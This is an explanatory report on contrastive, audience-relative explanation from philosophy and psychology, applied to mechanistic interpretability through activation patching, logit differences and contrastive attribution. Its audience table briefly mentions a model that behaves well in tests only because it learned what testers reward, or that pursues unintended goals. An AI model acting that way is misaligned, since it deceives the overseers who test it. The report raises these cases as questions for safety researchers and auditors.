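# Human explanation and mechanistic accounts of neural networks: contrast, selection and audience

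## How people explain, and what a mechanistic account of a network is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the insides of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and many of the systems that score applicants for loans or jobs. Its practitioners try to work out which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how. People who use these systems, or are affected by their decisions, often want to know why a system did what it did. In ordinary life, an explanation is an answer that one person gives to another, and philosophers and psychologists have spent decades studying what makes such an answer good. By their standards, a correct description of a network's parts may not explain anything to the person who asked.

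### Why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, describes a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is true, but most people would find it cheeky, because the father presumably wanted to hear that guests are coming. If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared he had caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch, the same reply would tell him what he needed to know, even though the wording of the question and the state of the lamp would be unchanged.

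Van Fraassen takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and his theory is mostly about how context determines which question someone has asked. His best-known example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he ate it rather than someone else. If the stress is on "apple", the question is why he ate that fruit rather than another in the garden. If the stress is on "eat", the question is why he ate the apple rather than, say, handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the last question but a poor one to the question about fruit, since another fruit would also have satisfied his hunger.

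In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the part of the book that gives the formal statement, van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things:

- the topic, P, which is the statement that the speaker takes to be true and wants explained;
- the contrast class, X, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the relevance relation, R, which fixes the kind of reason the speaker is after: the events that led up to something, the standing conditions that made it possible, a motive, a function.

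The question is then the triple Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". A person who gives this answer claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to the pair ⟨P, X⟩. Moving the stress in the Adam sentence changes X. In the porch-light story, X can stay the same (on rather than off) while R changes from a person's reasons to the path of a current.

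Speakers seldom state the contrast class, because the listener can usually tell what it is. A change of context can leave the same question without an answer. A mother asks why her eldest son, alone among his brothers, has paresis, a late disease of the brain that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. "Because he had untreated syphilis" answers her question. But if someone asks the same question at his country club, where everyone has just learned that all the members had untreated syphilis, nobody can answer it.

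The relevance relation matters as much. Van Fraassen borrows the example of a road death from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician would give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen thinks that in one sense these answers cannot be added together into a complete explanation, because each holds fixed something that another varies. The planner considers what would have happened with a clear view and the same brakes, while the carriage-builder keeps the shrubs and varies the brakes. Science supplies the list of factors that made a difference to the death, and the context of the question determines which of them are relevant.

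The theory is weaker on what makes one answer better than another. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, record the objection that van Fraassen never specifies what may count as a relevance relation, but they treat this gap as an advantage and suggest that the users of an AI system should supply the relation. Van Fraassen also admits that he is less confident in his account of how to grade answers. He proposes that a good answer should favour the topic over its rivals, which it can do without making the topic more probable. In his example, ten candidates out of a thousand start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, one of them is far more probable than any other, although its probability has fallen to 0.090. He offers no formula for weighing this against the other merits of an answer.

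### Fact, foil and the difference between them

The philosopher Peter Lipton gives a sharper test in *Making a Difference*. In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative that the speaker compares it with. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the two, which on Lipton's account is usually a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q. He models this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

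The explanation of a famine in India depends on the choice of foil. Drought explains why the famine struck this year rather than in other years, when the rains came. It does not explain why famine struck India rather than other countries with the same drought, but the Indian government's failure to build up food reserves might. Both were causes of the famine, but each explains it only against the right foil.

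Lipton arrived at his condition partly by criticizing a looser one from David Lewis, who had proposed that an answer must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and on his account the invitation from Monash explains this. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, since it could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would fail Lipton's, because there would be a matching invitation from Oxford. Psychologists have reached a similar view. Hilton (1991) points out that the United States could not have dropped the atomic bomb on Japan unless the two countries had been at war, but the war does not explain the decision to drop it, because they would have been at war even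 if the bomb had not been dropped.

Lipton calls his condition too simple. Real cases tend to differ in several respects at once, and some of the differences have opposing effects. The condition is also hard to apply when there is only one case to look at. If the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer to supply the history of the foil, the fall. Ideally, he writes, an investigator would compare an instance with itself, such as Smith with the same Smith in a world where Smith never fell ill. Nobody can observe that world, so people compare Smith with Jones instead.

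### What listeners expect

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature to the people who build explanation tools, drawing on a survey of more than 250 social science publications. Miller, a computer scientist, complained that most of his colleagues relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He argued that experts in a model are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

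Miller reports four main findings. First, people ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another, and they are good at guessing the alternative, or foil, when it is unspoken. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either act. Second, people expect explanations to select one or a few of an event's many causes. In van Fraassen's example, small changes in the Irish elk's speed, hooves or migration habits might have saved it from extinction, but biologists cite its enormous antlers. Formal models of explanation try to reproduce this kind of choice. Third, causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause of the generalisation. Fourth,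 explaining is a social act, in which the explainer fits each answer to what they think the listener already believes.

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why the program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. The answer doesn't mention eyes or wings. The user then asks how the program arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. Most of the evidence behind the review comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to machines by arguing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. This is a plausible prediction about users, but it needs its own tests.

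If a good explanation depends on the listener, it may persuade without being true. Miller notes that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that a less likely explanation is sometimes more convincing. Kim (2018) raises the same worry in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*. A biomedical researcher who gives a kindergartner a paper on chromosome 21 to explain why his brother has Down's syndrome has given a correct but useless explanation. But if explanations did not have to be correct at all, a hypnotist could explain anything to anyone. Kim proposes testing what the listener can do afterwards. A boy has grasped the explanation that greenhouse gases warmed the planet if he can say, reliably and not by luck, what would have happened without the rise in those gases. Repeating the explanation is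 not enough. Kim also requires the explanation to be reasonably accurate.

An explanation is audience-relative if its quality depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the network does, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

### Whether every explanation has a foil

Miller's first finding, which he states without exceptions, is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened. Lipton claims only that many why-questions are like this. The stronger claim has met resistance, especially from philosophers thinking about science. John Worrall, in a review of van Fraassen's book that Naik and Turán summarise, objected that the contrastive approach does not fit scientific explanation, and that contexts and relevance relations add needless complexity. A physicist who derives the tides from gravity seems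 to explain them without contrasting them with anything else.

The usual reply is that the foil is implicit. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, attributes a clear statement of this view to George Botterill and illustrates it with a sample of copper that burned green. Someone who asks why may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning at all, or why this sample burned green rather than the others. The three questions need different answers, so we can't tell what would count as a satisfactory answer until the speaker settles on one question.

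That shows that many plain questions are ambiguous, but not that every one of them hides a contrast. Shan reports Paul Markwick's reply that a person might want to know what produces a green flame without thinking of yellow or red ones. A defender of the universal claim can insist that the foil is then the absence of a green flame, but Victor Gijsbers calls this move ad hoc, made only to save the theory. Miller himself reports a similar objection from Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who hold that people ask plain questions out of curiosity and that a good answer follows an unbroken chain of causes. They think contrastive questions typically come from people who expected something else.

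Gijsbers also offers a compromise, in which a contrastive explanation is part of a larger, non-contrastive one that would cover every possible foil. He concedes that no one has ever given an explanation of the larger kind. The universal claim therefore looks too strong, but people who are surprised or disappointed by an outcome do nearly always have an alternative in mind. Markwick's question about the green flame is a request for a mechanism, which Lipton had allowed for. In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, he wrote that when the thing to explain is a regularity, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer, the explanation is the mechanism that links the cause to the effect.

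### Inside a network

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes its idea of mechanistic explanation from the life sciences. Such an explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and how they are organised to produce the phenomenon being explained. A mechanistic account of a neural network likewise describes the network's internal parts, what each does, and how together they cause a behaviour.

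A network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting list is the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and in the simplest case the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes activations for every token's position at every layer, and its output scores rank all the possible next tokens.

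A network small enough to work out by hand can tell Miller's spider from his beetle. Its inputs are the numbers of legs, eyes and wings, and its one middle layer has three units. The leg unit subtracts six from the number of legs and replaces any negative result with zero. The eye unit copies the number of eyes, and the wing unit copies the number of wings. The score for "spider" is three times the leg unit's activation, and the score for "beetle" is one plus the wing unit's activation. A spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings; in Miller's simple scheme, a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings. The first two columns of figures below give the ordinary runs.

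| | Image J (spider) | Beetle image | J with leg unit patched | J with eye unit patched | J with wing unit patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Eye unit | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Wing unit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spider score | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Beetle score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The other three columns show activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another run and observes how the output changes. Here the replacements come from the beetle run. Patching the leg unit lowers the spider score from 6 to 0, and the network labels image J a beetle. Patching the wing unit reduces the logit difference (the gap between the two scores) from 5 to 3 but doesn't change the label. Patching the eye unit changes nothing.

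The eye unit's activation records the number of eyes perfectly, and spiders and beetles do differ in their eyes. Someone who knew about animals but not about this network might well explain the label by pointing to the eight eyes in the picture. That explanation would sound convincing but be unfaithful, because the eye unit has no influence on either score. Millière and Buckner illustrate the general point with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. Finding information inside a network shows that it is present, but only an intervention such as patching can show whether the network uses it.

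Patching also comes close to the experiment that Lipton thought impossible. A researcher can run a network twice on the same image, changing one internal number and holding everything else fixed, whereas Smith cannot live his life twice. The image that supplies the replacement number serves as the foil. If that image had shown another spider with eight legs, patching the leg unit would not have changed the label, just as untreated syphilis explains nothing in the country club example.

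A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something. In the toy network, the leg unit is a feature for "more than six legs". A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carries out a particular behaviour. The toy network's circuit for recognising spiders runs from the leg count through the leg unit to the spider score. In large networks, a feature is typically spread over many activations, and any one activation may take part in many features, so researchers have to find the features before they can trace a circuit. The effects of separate components also may not add up, and a patch can put a network into a state that no real input would produce.

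The toy network has twenty weights, including the constants it adds. In order, they are 1, 0, 0, −6, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. With this list and the rules of calculation, a reader can predict every label the network will give. But the reader has to work through the list to discover that legs matter most and eyes don't matter at all, and a large language model has many billions of weights. Millière and Buckner hold that a complete mathematical description of such a model would, on its own, be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context.

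Size is not the only difficulty. Van Fraassen imagines an omniscient being who has all the information that any explanation could need, and argues that this information becomes an explanation only in relation to somebody's question. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A full deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine may not help the owner, since many of the causes it lists also make the car run normally. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running as it should.

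### Who asks

Liao and Varshney (2022) write in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that full transparency about a system's inner workings does not guarantee that the person receiving the explanation can make sense of it. They list the groups who commonly want explanations of AI systems: developers, businesses that adopt a system, people who use it to make decisions, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. In earlier work, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions concerning 16 applications, which they sorted into nine categories. Some questions are explicitly contrastive, such as why the system did not make a different prediction. Others concern the training data or the system's overall performance, which an explanation of a single prediction would not cover.

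Five audiences matter most in this report. End users use an AI system or its output. Decision subjects are people about whom a system makes or informs a decision. They may have most use for a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. Regulators write and enforce the rules. Safety researchers look for dangerous tendencies in models. Auditors are people outside the development team who check a model or system against a stated standard.

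| Audience | A typical question | The likely foil |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Why did the system give me this answer? | The answer that the user expected |
| Decision subject | Why did the company turn me down? | Acceptance |
| Regulator | Can the people who run this system understand its output well enough to oversee it? | None; the question concerns the system as a whole |
| Safety researcher | Why does the model behave well in our tests? | Good behaviour for some other reason, such as having learned what testers reward |
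| Auditor | Does the model pursue a goal that its developers did not intend? | The goal that they did intend |

The same person may need different explanations at different times. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor using a program that estimates patients' risks. She wants an overview of the system when she starts using it, and the reasons behind a patient's score when she is treating that patient.

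## A house fire: choosing one cause for one listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, supply a formula for ranking answers, which van Fraassen did not have. They treat an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener and measure its quality by how much it improves the listener's decisions.

In one of their examples, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he knows too little about fires to say whether either of them matters. He thinks four causal structures are equally likely:

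- roof alone: the thatch caused the fire, and the drought made no difference;
- drought alone: the drought caused the fire, and the thatch made no difference;
- both needed: neither would have caused the fire without the other;
- either enough: each would have caused the fire by itself.

The truth is "both needed", and Alice knows it. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He assumes that whatever caused this fire could also cause one at his house. Harding and colleagues give him these rewards:

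| | Roof alone | Drought alone | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

### What the words tell Bob

Suppose Alice says "because the roof was thatched". In the model, this means that the thatch was an actual cause of the fire, an event that contributed to it. The simplest test for an actual cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. In "either enough", this test wrongly rules out the thatch, because the drought would have started the fire anyway. Most philosophers therefore also consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The thatch would have made the difference if there had been no drought, so it still counts as a cause in "either enough".

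The model starts with a literal listener, who takes the message at face value. He rules out every structure in which the message is false and rescales the rest:

P(structure | message) ∝ Prior(structure) × [1 if the message is true in that structure, 0 if not]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bob began by giving each structure a probability of one quarter. The message rules out "drought alone", so the other three rise to one third each. "Because there was a drought" would have ruled out "roof alone" instead, again leaving three structures at one third each. The two answers are equally informative, since each raises the probability of the true structure from a quarter to a third.

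Bob knew about the thatch before he asked, but he learns from Alice's answer that it mattered. An earlier formal definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl requires an explanation to cite something the listener did not already know, so it would disqualify her answer.

### What Alice should say

Replacing the roof always gives Bob 0. His expected reward for keeping it is −1/2 if Alice says nothing, −1 if she cites the thatch and −1/3 if she cites the drought. All three are below zero, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof whatever Alice said. With these rewards, her choice of words matters only because the model allows Bob to make mistakes. He picks each action with a probability that rises with its expected reward:

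P(action | message) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the action, given the message)

The number β measures how reliably Bob picks the better option. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he approaches perfect rationality. With β set to 1 for illustration, he replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought and 0.62 after hearing nothing.

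Alice knows that both causes were needed, so keeping the roof would lower Bob's reward by 1. A message's usefulness is the reward she expects Bob to receive after hearing it. This is −0.27 if she mentions the thatch, −0.42 if she mentions the drought, and −0.38 if she says nothing. The drought answer is true and as informative as the thatch answer, but it is worse than silence because it makes Bob think his roof is more likely to be harmless.

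Messages also take effort to produce and to understand. The model combines both kinds of effort in a single cost, which Alice subtracts from the usefulness:

P(Alice sends the message) ∝ exp(β′ × [usefulness − cost])

Here β′ measures how reliably Alice picks the best message. If she told Bob that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought, he would know the whole truth, but he would still replace his roof with probability 0.73, the same as after the shorter answer. The shorter answer is therefore better if the longer one takes any more effort to give. Miller's finding that people expect selective explanations thus follows from the model without being assumed.

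A longer explanation is sometimes better. In another example, Bob's milk is gone, and both of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank it. Bob gains 1 point if he confronts both of them and 0 if he confronts only one. If Alice names only Charlie, Bob can't tell whether Charlie acted alone, and he has an even chance of doing the right thing. Naming both raises his expected gain by half a point, so Alice should do it unless the effort of saying the extra words outweighs that gain. The wording of an explanation also affects how much effort it takes. If a short circuit was the most noteworthy event of the year, "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" cites the same cause as "the short circuit caused the fire", but is harder for most listeners to understand.

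### What Bob can read into her choice

Listeners also learn from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice has time to mention only one thing and says "because you were late", Bob can infer that Charlie is not cross about the birthday.

The model captures this with a pragmatic listener, who asks how likely Alice would have been to send this message in each structure:

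P(structure | message) ∝ Prior(structure) × P(Alice sends the message in that structure)

Suppose Alice can give only the two short answers about the fire, both take the same effort to say, and she always picks the more useful one. She will cite the thatch whenever it was a cause, and the drought only when it acted alone. If a pragmatic Bob hears about the thatch, he still assigns probability one third to each of the three remaining structures. But if he hears about the drought, he concludes that the thatch played no part, and he keeps his roof with probability 0.73.

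The goodness of an explanation is the gain in the listener's expected reward:

Goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

Both terms use the rewards for the true structure. For the thatch, the goodness is −0.27 − (−0.38) = 0.11. For the drought, it is −0.73 − (−0.38) = −0.35, because Bob draws a false conclusion about his roof from a true statement.

### The same fire, a different decision

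Harding and colleagues also imagine that Bob might be thinking of moving to an area without droughts. If Alice considers this decision and the one about the roof equally likely, the two answers are equally useful. If Bob already knows that the drought was a cause, it becomes more useful to mention the thatch.

In a variant that is not in their paper, the fire is the same but the listener is Carol, who is deciding whether to rent a thatched cottage in a county that never has droughts. She knows exactly what Bob knew at the start. Renting gives her 1 if the cottage is safe and −1 if it isn't, and declining gives her 0. The cottage is safe under "drought alone" and "both needed", and unsafe under the other two structures.

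If Carol takes the answers literally, her expected reward for renting is −1/3 after hearing about the thatch and +1/3 after hearing about the drought. Even a perfectly rational Carol would therefore decline after the first answer and rent after the second. Since the fire needed both causes, renting is the right choice, and the drought is the better answer. With the same settings as for Bob, the goodness of each answer is:

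| Answer | Bob: replace the thatched roof? | Carol: rent the thatched cottage? |
|---|---|---|
| "Because the roof was thatched" | +0.11 | −0.23 |
| "Because there was a drought" | −0.35 | +0.23 |

Harding and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret Hanson's road death. Van Fraassen saw a different relevance relation behind each answer. They think instead that the physician, the barrister and the others are describing parts of one causal model, and that readers guess each speaker's audience from the speaker's job. A cause is worth citing when the listener's best action depends on it, so if the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's haemorrhage would not help.

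### Why usefulness is not enough

Many useful messages explain nothing, so usefulness alone does not make a message an explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but doesn't know that men cannot become pregnant, would be less surprised after hearing about the pills. But the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant. This is a problem for Peter Gärdenfors's earlier theory, which treats an explanation as information that would have made the fact less surprising.

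Harding and colleagues reply that "because" must be followed by an actual cause. The man would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so "because he takes birth control pills" is false, even if it reassures the listener. The pills are like the toy network's eye unit, which had no influence on the label.

This reply settles what a "because" message means, but it doesn't stop Alice from sending a false one, because the formula for her choice includes only the listener's reward and the effort of sending the message. Suppose the drought alone had caused the fire, and Carol takes what she hears literally. The true answer, "because there was a drought", would lead Carol to rent the safe cottage with probability 0.58. The false answer that the fire had needed both causes would raise that probability to 0.73. Under the model, Alice would prefer the false answer unless it took enough extra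 effort.

Likewise, an explanation of an image classifier's label can be true of the picture and useful to the listener without being faithful to the network. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one program to describe a picture and another to guess the classifier's label from the description alone. For a chest X-ray, the description might list fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung. The training favours descriptions that are true of the picture and that help the listener guess the label, with an adjustable weight on the second. It can also adapt descriptions to listeners with different levels of technical knowledge. In a study with human readers, the descriptions improved their guesses. But the training score does not depend on whether the classifier relied on the listed findings.

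### Listeners with no particular decision

Most people who ask "why?" do not have one known decision in mind. Harding and colleagues remark that if they did, they could simply ask what to do. For other cases, the researchers propose a stand-in for that decision, called the manipulation game. The listener chooses one factor to change and scores a point in every possible set of circumstances where changing it would change the outcome. The points are added up, each weighted by the probability of its circumstances.

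Suppose the probability of a drought is 0.8 and the probability of a thatched roof is 0.2. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so the roof scores 0.8. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so the roof scores 0.2.

| Factor changed | Roof alone | Drought alone | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
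| Roof | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If Alice answers "because the roof was thatched", a literal Bob expects (1 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 2/3 of a point from changing the roof and 1/3 from changing the drought. If she names the drought instead, the figures swap. Bob therefore does best by changing whichever cause Alice names, so she should name the one whose change would make the larger difference, which is the rare cause when both are needed and the common cause when either is enough.

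### What people choose to cite

Psychologists had already found this pattern. They call a cause abnormal if it is unusual or breaks a rule. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested both kinds in *Inference From Explanation*. Some participants watched two balls roll towards a third, each through a barrier. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Both balls got through, and the third ball rolled through a gate. Other participants saw a story about an office with a motion detector. The boss had told one of two employees to stay away, but both came in and the detector went off. The experimenters varied whether the outcome needed both events or only one, and asked participants to choose between two explanations, each citing one event.

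In the first experiment, with 154 people after exclusions, 89% cited the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events, but only 32% did when either event was enough. In the second, 143 people judged both kinds of case, and 87% and 33% cited the abnormal event, respectively. Not everyone followed this pattern, as 44 of the 143 cited the abnormal event both times.

Participants in the experiments also read an explanation by a fictional observer named Ben and had to infer what he had seen. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that Ben had cited the abnormal event, they averaged 85 when they knew that the outcome needed both events and 41 when they knew that either was enough. In the second experiment, they knew which event was abnormal and had to infer the causal structure. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both events were needed, they averaged 74 after an explanation citing the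 abnormal event and 27 after one citing the normal event. The average of 74 is close to the probability that Bayes' rule gives if Ben chose as the participants themselves had, which is 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33), or about 73%. These results are good evidence that listeners use their knowledge of how speakers choose, as the pragmatic listener does.

Researchers agree less about why people cite abnormal causes. One theory is that they want to assign blame. That might explain the case of the disobedient employee, but Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, had already found the same pattern with animations of physical objects, such as balls, which people don't blame.

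Another theory is that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that an abnormal event makes its normal alternative easy to imagine. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this idea into a measure of how strong a cause seems. The measure predicted that an abnormal event would seem less of a cause when either event alone was enough to produce the outcome, and two studies confirmed this. It also implies that the effect of one broken norm should depend on whether the other event breaks a norm too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found this in a study that tested moral norms with 1,000 participants and norms about how things should function with 3,000. This theory doesn't involve a listener, so the selection pattern alone cannot show that speakers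 are trying to be useful.

A better test keeps the causes the same and changes what the listener can do. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues did this with 590 people in an imaginary game show. Two switches had both turned on, although one was likely to and the other was unlikely to, and the team had won or lost a point. A teammate who did not know the probabilities asked why. She could then adjust one switch before the next round. Participants could cite either switch or say that both explanations were equally good.

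Across twelve conditions, the experimenters varied the causal structure, whether the team was trying to win points or avoid losing them, and what the teammate could do to a switch. If both switches must be on to win a point and she can turn one on, she should choose the unlikely switch, which gives an 80% chance of a point, compared with 20% if she chooses the likely one. If both must be on to lose a point and she can cut one switch's chance of coming on to 10%, she should choose the likely switch, which leaves a 2% risk instead of 8%, so the usual preference for the abnormal cause should reverse.

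Participants tended to cite the switch that was best to adjust, which supports the idea that speakers choose causes for their usefulness. But participants said "equally good" more often when explaining than when choosing a switch to adjust themselves. A model based on usefulness alone had a correlation of 0.61 with their explanations. A model based on accuracy alone, which here meant not singling out one switch when both were causes, had a correlation of 0.47. A combined model, with a weight of 0.84 on usefulness, reached 0.81. The formula for Alice's choice has no accuracy term, so these results support a model similar to the house-fire model, in a setting where the listener's goal was unusually clear.

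### A speaker who knows everything and wants only to help

Harding and colleagues assume that Alice knows the true causal structure and has no aims of her own, though they say future work could drop both assumptions. In practice, a researcher who has traced part of a large network knows only some of its causes, and a company explaining its own system may want to protect its reputation or avoid a complaint.

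In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of their paper, Harding and colleagues acknowledge that scientists often ask why-questions that no concrete decision depends on. They say extending the model to these questions will take more philosophical work.

The model of explanation also assumes that the listener already knows which factors might matter and is unsure only how they are connected. Bob understood "thatch" and "drought" before he asked. Most people who use a language model have never heard of its features or circuits, so anyone who cites them in an explanation must first explain what they are. The model of explanation does not yet include that step.

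## Why this word rather than that one: predictions explained against an alternative

Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking" as the next word. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) tried to work out which words in the prompt were responsible. When they asked only why the model predicted "barking", a standard method attributed the prediction mostly to "from". "From" does call for a verb ending in "-ing", but that would explain "crying" or "walking" just as well. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the answer was "dog". When they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", the answer was "stop", which suggests that something unwelcome is coming.

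The foil matters here for the same reason as in Lipton's famine example. The next word must have the right part of speech, tense, number and meaning, and asking only why the model predicted that word mixes together the evidence for all of these. If the foil also meets most of these requirements, only the others need explaining. Researchers developed many of their methods for this kind of question on GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones.

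### One score minus another

In its last step, a language model scores every word in its vocabulary. By then it has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, the final activation h, and each word has its own list of weights, w. To get a word's score, or logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

logit(word) = w_word · h

Subtracting the foil's logit from the fact's gives the logit difference:

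logit(fact) − logit(foil) = w_fact · h − w_foil · h = (w_fact − w_foil) · h

The activation h depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both words. Choosing a different foil changes w_fact − w_foil.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, h has 768 entries. Suppose it had only two and that, for the dog prompt, h = (2, 1). The first entry might record how unwelcome the next thing is likely to be, and the second how much it has to do with dogs. With some invented weights, the scores are:

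| Word | Weights | From the first entry | From the second entry | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| crying | (3, −1) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| walking | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For "barking" rather than "crying", w_fact − w_foil is (0, 2) and the logit difference is 2. All of it comes from the second entry, because the first adds 6 to both words' logits. For "barking" rather than "walking", w_fact − w_foil is (3, 0) and the logit difference is 6, all from the first entry. For most pairs, both entries contribute to the difference. For "crying" rather than "walking", the first entry contributes 6 and the second −2. Lipton called his own condition too simple because of cases like this.

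The logit difference also determines how many times more probable one word is than another. A model converts its logits to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the ratio of two words' probabilities is e raised to their logit difference. In the toy example, "barking" is about seven times as probable as "crying". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a logit difference of 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1.

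Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already used this subtraction on programs that sort texts into categories. They call u = w_fact − w_foil the contrastive direction, and they keep only the part of h that lies along it:

C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

In the toy example, this projection turns (2, 1) into (0, 1) when the foil is "crying" and into (2, 0) when it is "walking". The projection removes the component at right angles to u, which adds the same amount to both logits, so the difference between them doesn't change. When the foil is "crying", the logit of "barking" falls from 7 to 1 and that of "crying" from 5 to −1, and the difference is still 2.

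Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to a model that reads a short biography and picks one of 27 professions. They removed the information about gender from the final activation and projected the result onto the contrastive direction. They then measured how far this lowered the fact's share of the probability that the model gave to the fact and the foil together. The share fell by 0.80 for "paralegal" rather than "attorney", but by only 0.08 for "nurse" rather than "physician". In the training data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men.

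In another test, they hid the names and pronouns in the text instead. The share for "paralegal" fell by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.02 against "composer". The effects may be smaller because hiding these words leaves any other clues to gender in place. The answer to whether gender affected the label "paralegal" depends on the foil, and an average over all 26 foils would hide the foil that matters most.

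### Testing the foil on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig wanted to trace the difference back to the words of the prompt. The most direct of their three methods erases one word at a time:

contrastive score of a word = (fall in the fact's score when the word is erased) − (fall in the foil's score)

Suppose erasing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" from 7 to 3 and of "crying" from 5 to 1, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" from 7 to 5 and leaves "crying" at 5. Without a foil, "from" scores 4 and "dog" scores 2. With "crying" as the foil, "from" scores 0 and "dog" still scores 2. The other two methods estimate such effects from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly. This takes less computation than running the model again for every word.

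The first test of the methods used pairs of sentences in which grammar settles the choice of word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A good explanation of this choice should point to "teenagers". Without a foil, the erasure method ranked an average of 0.70 wrong words above the right one in sentences of this type. With the ungrammatical word as the foil, the average fell to 0.14. Across five kinds of grammatical rule and two models, explanations with a foil usually agreed better with the grammar than those without one.

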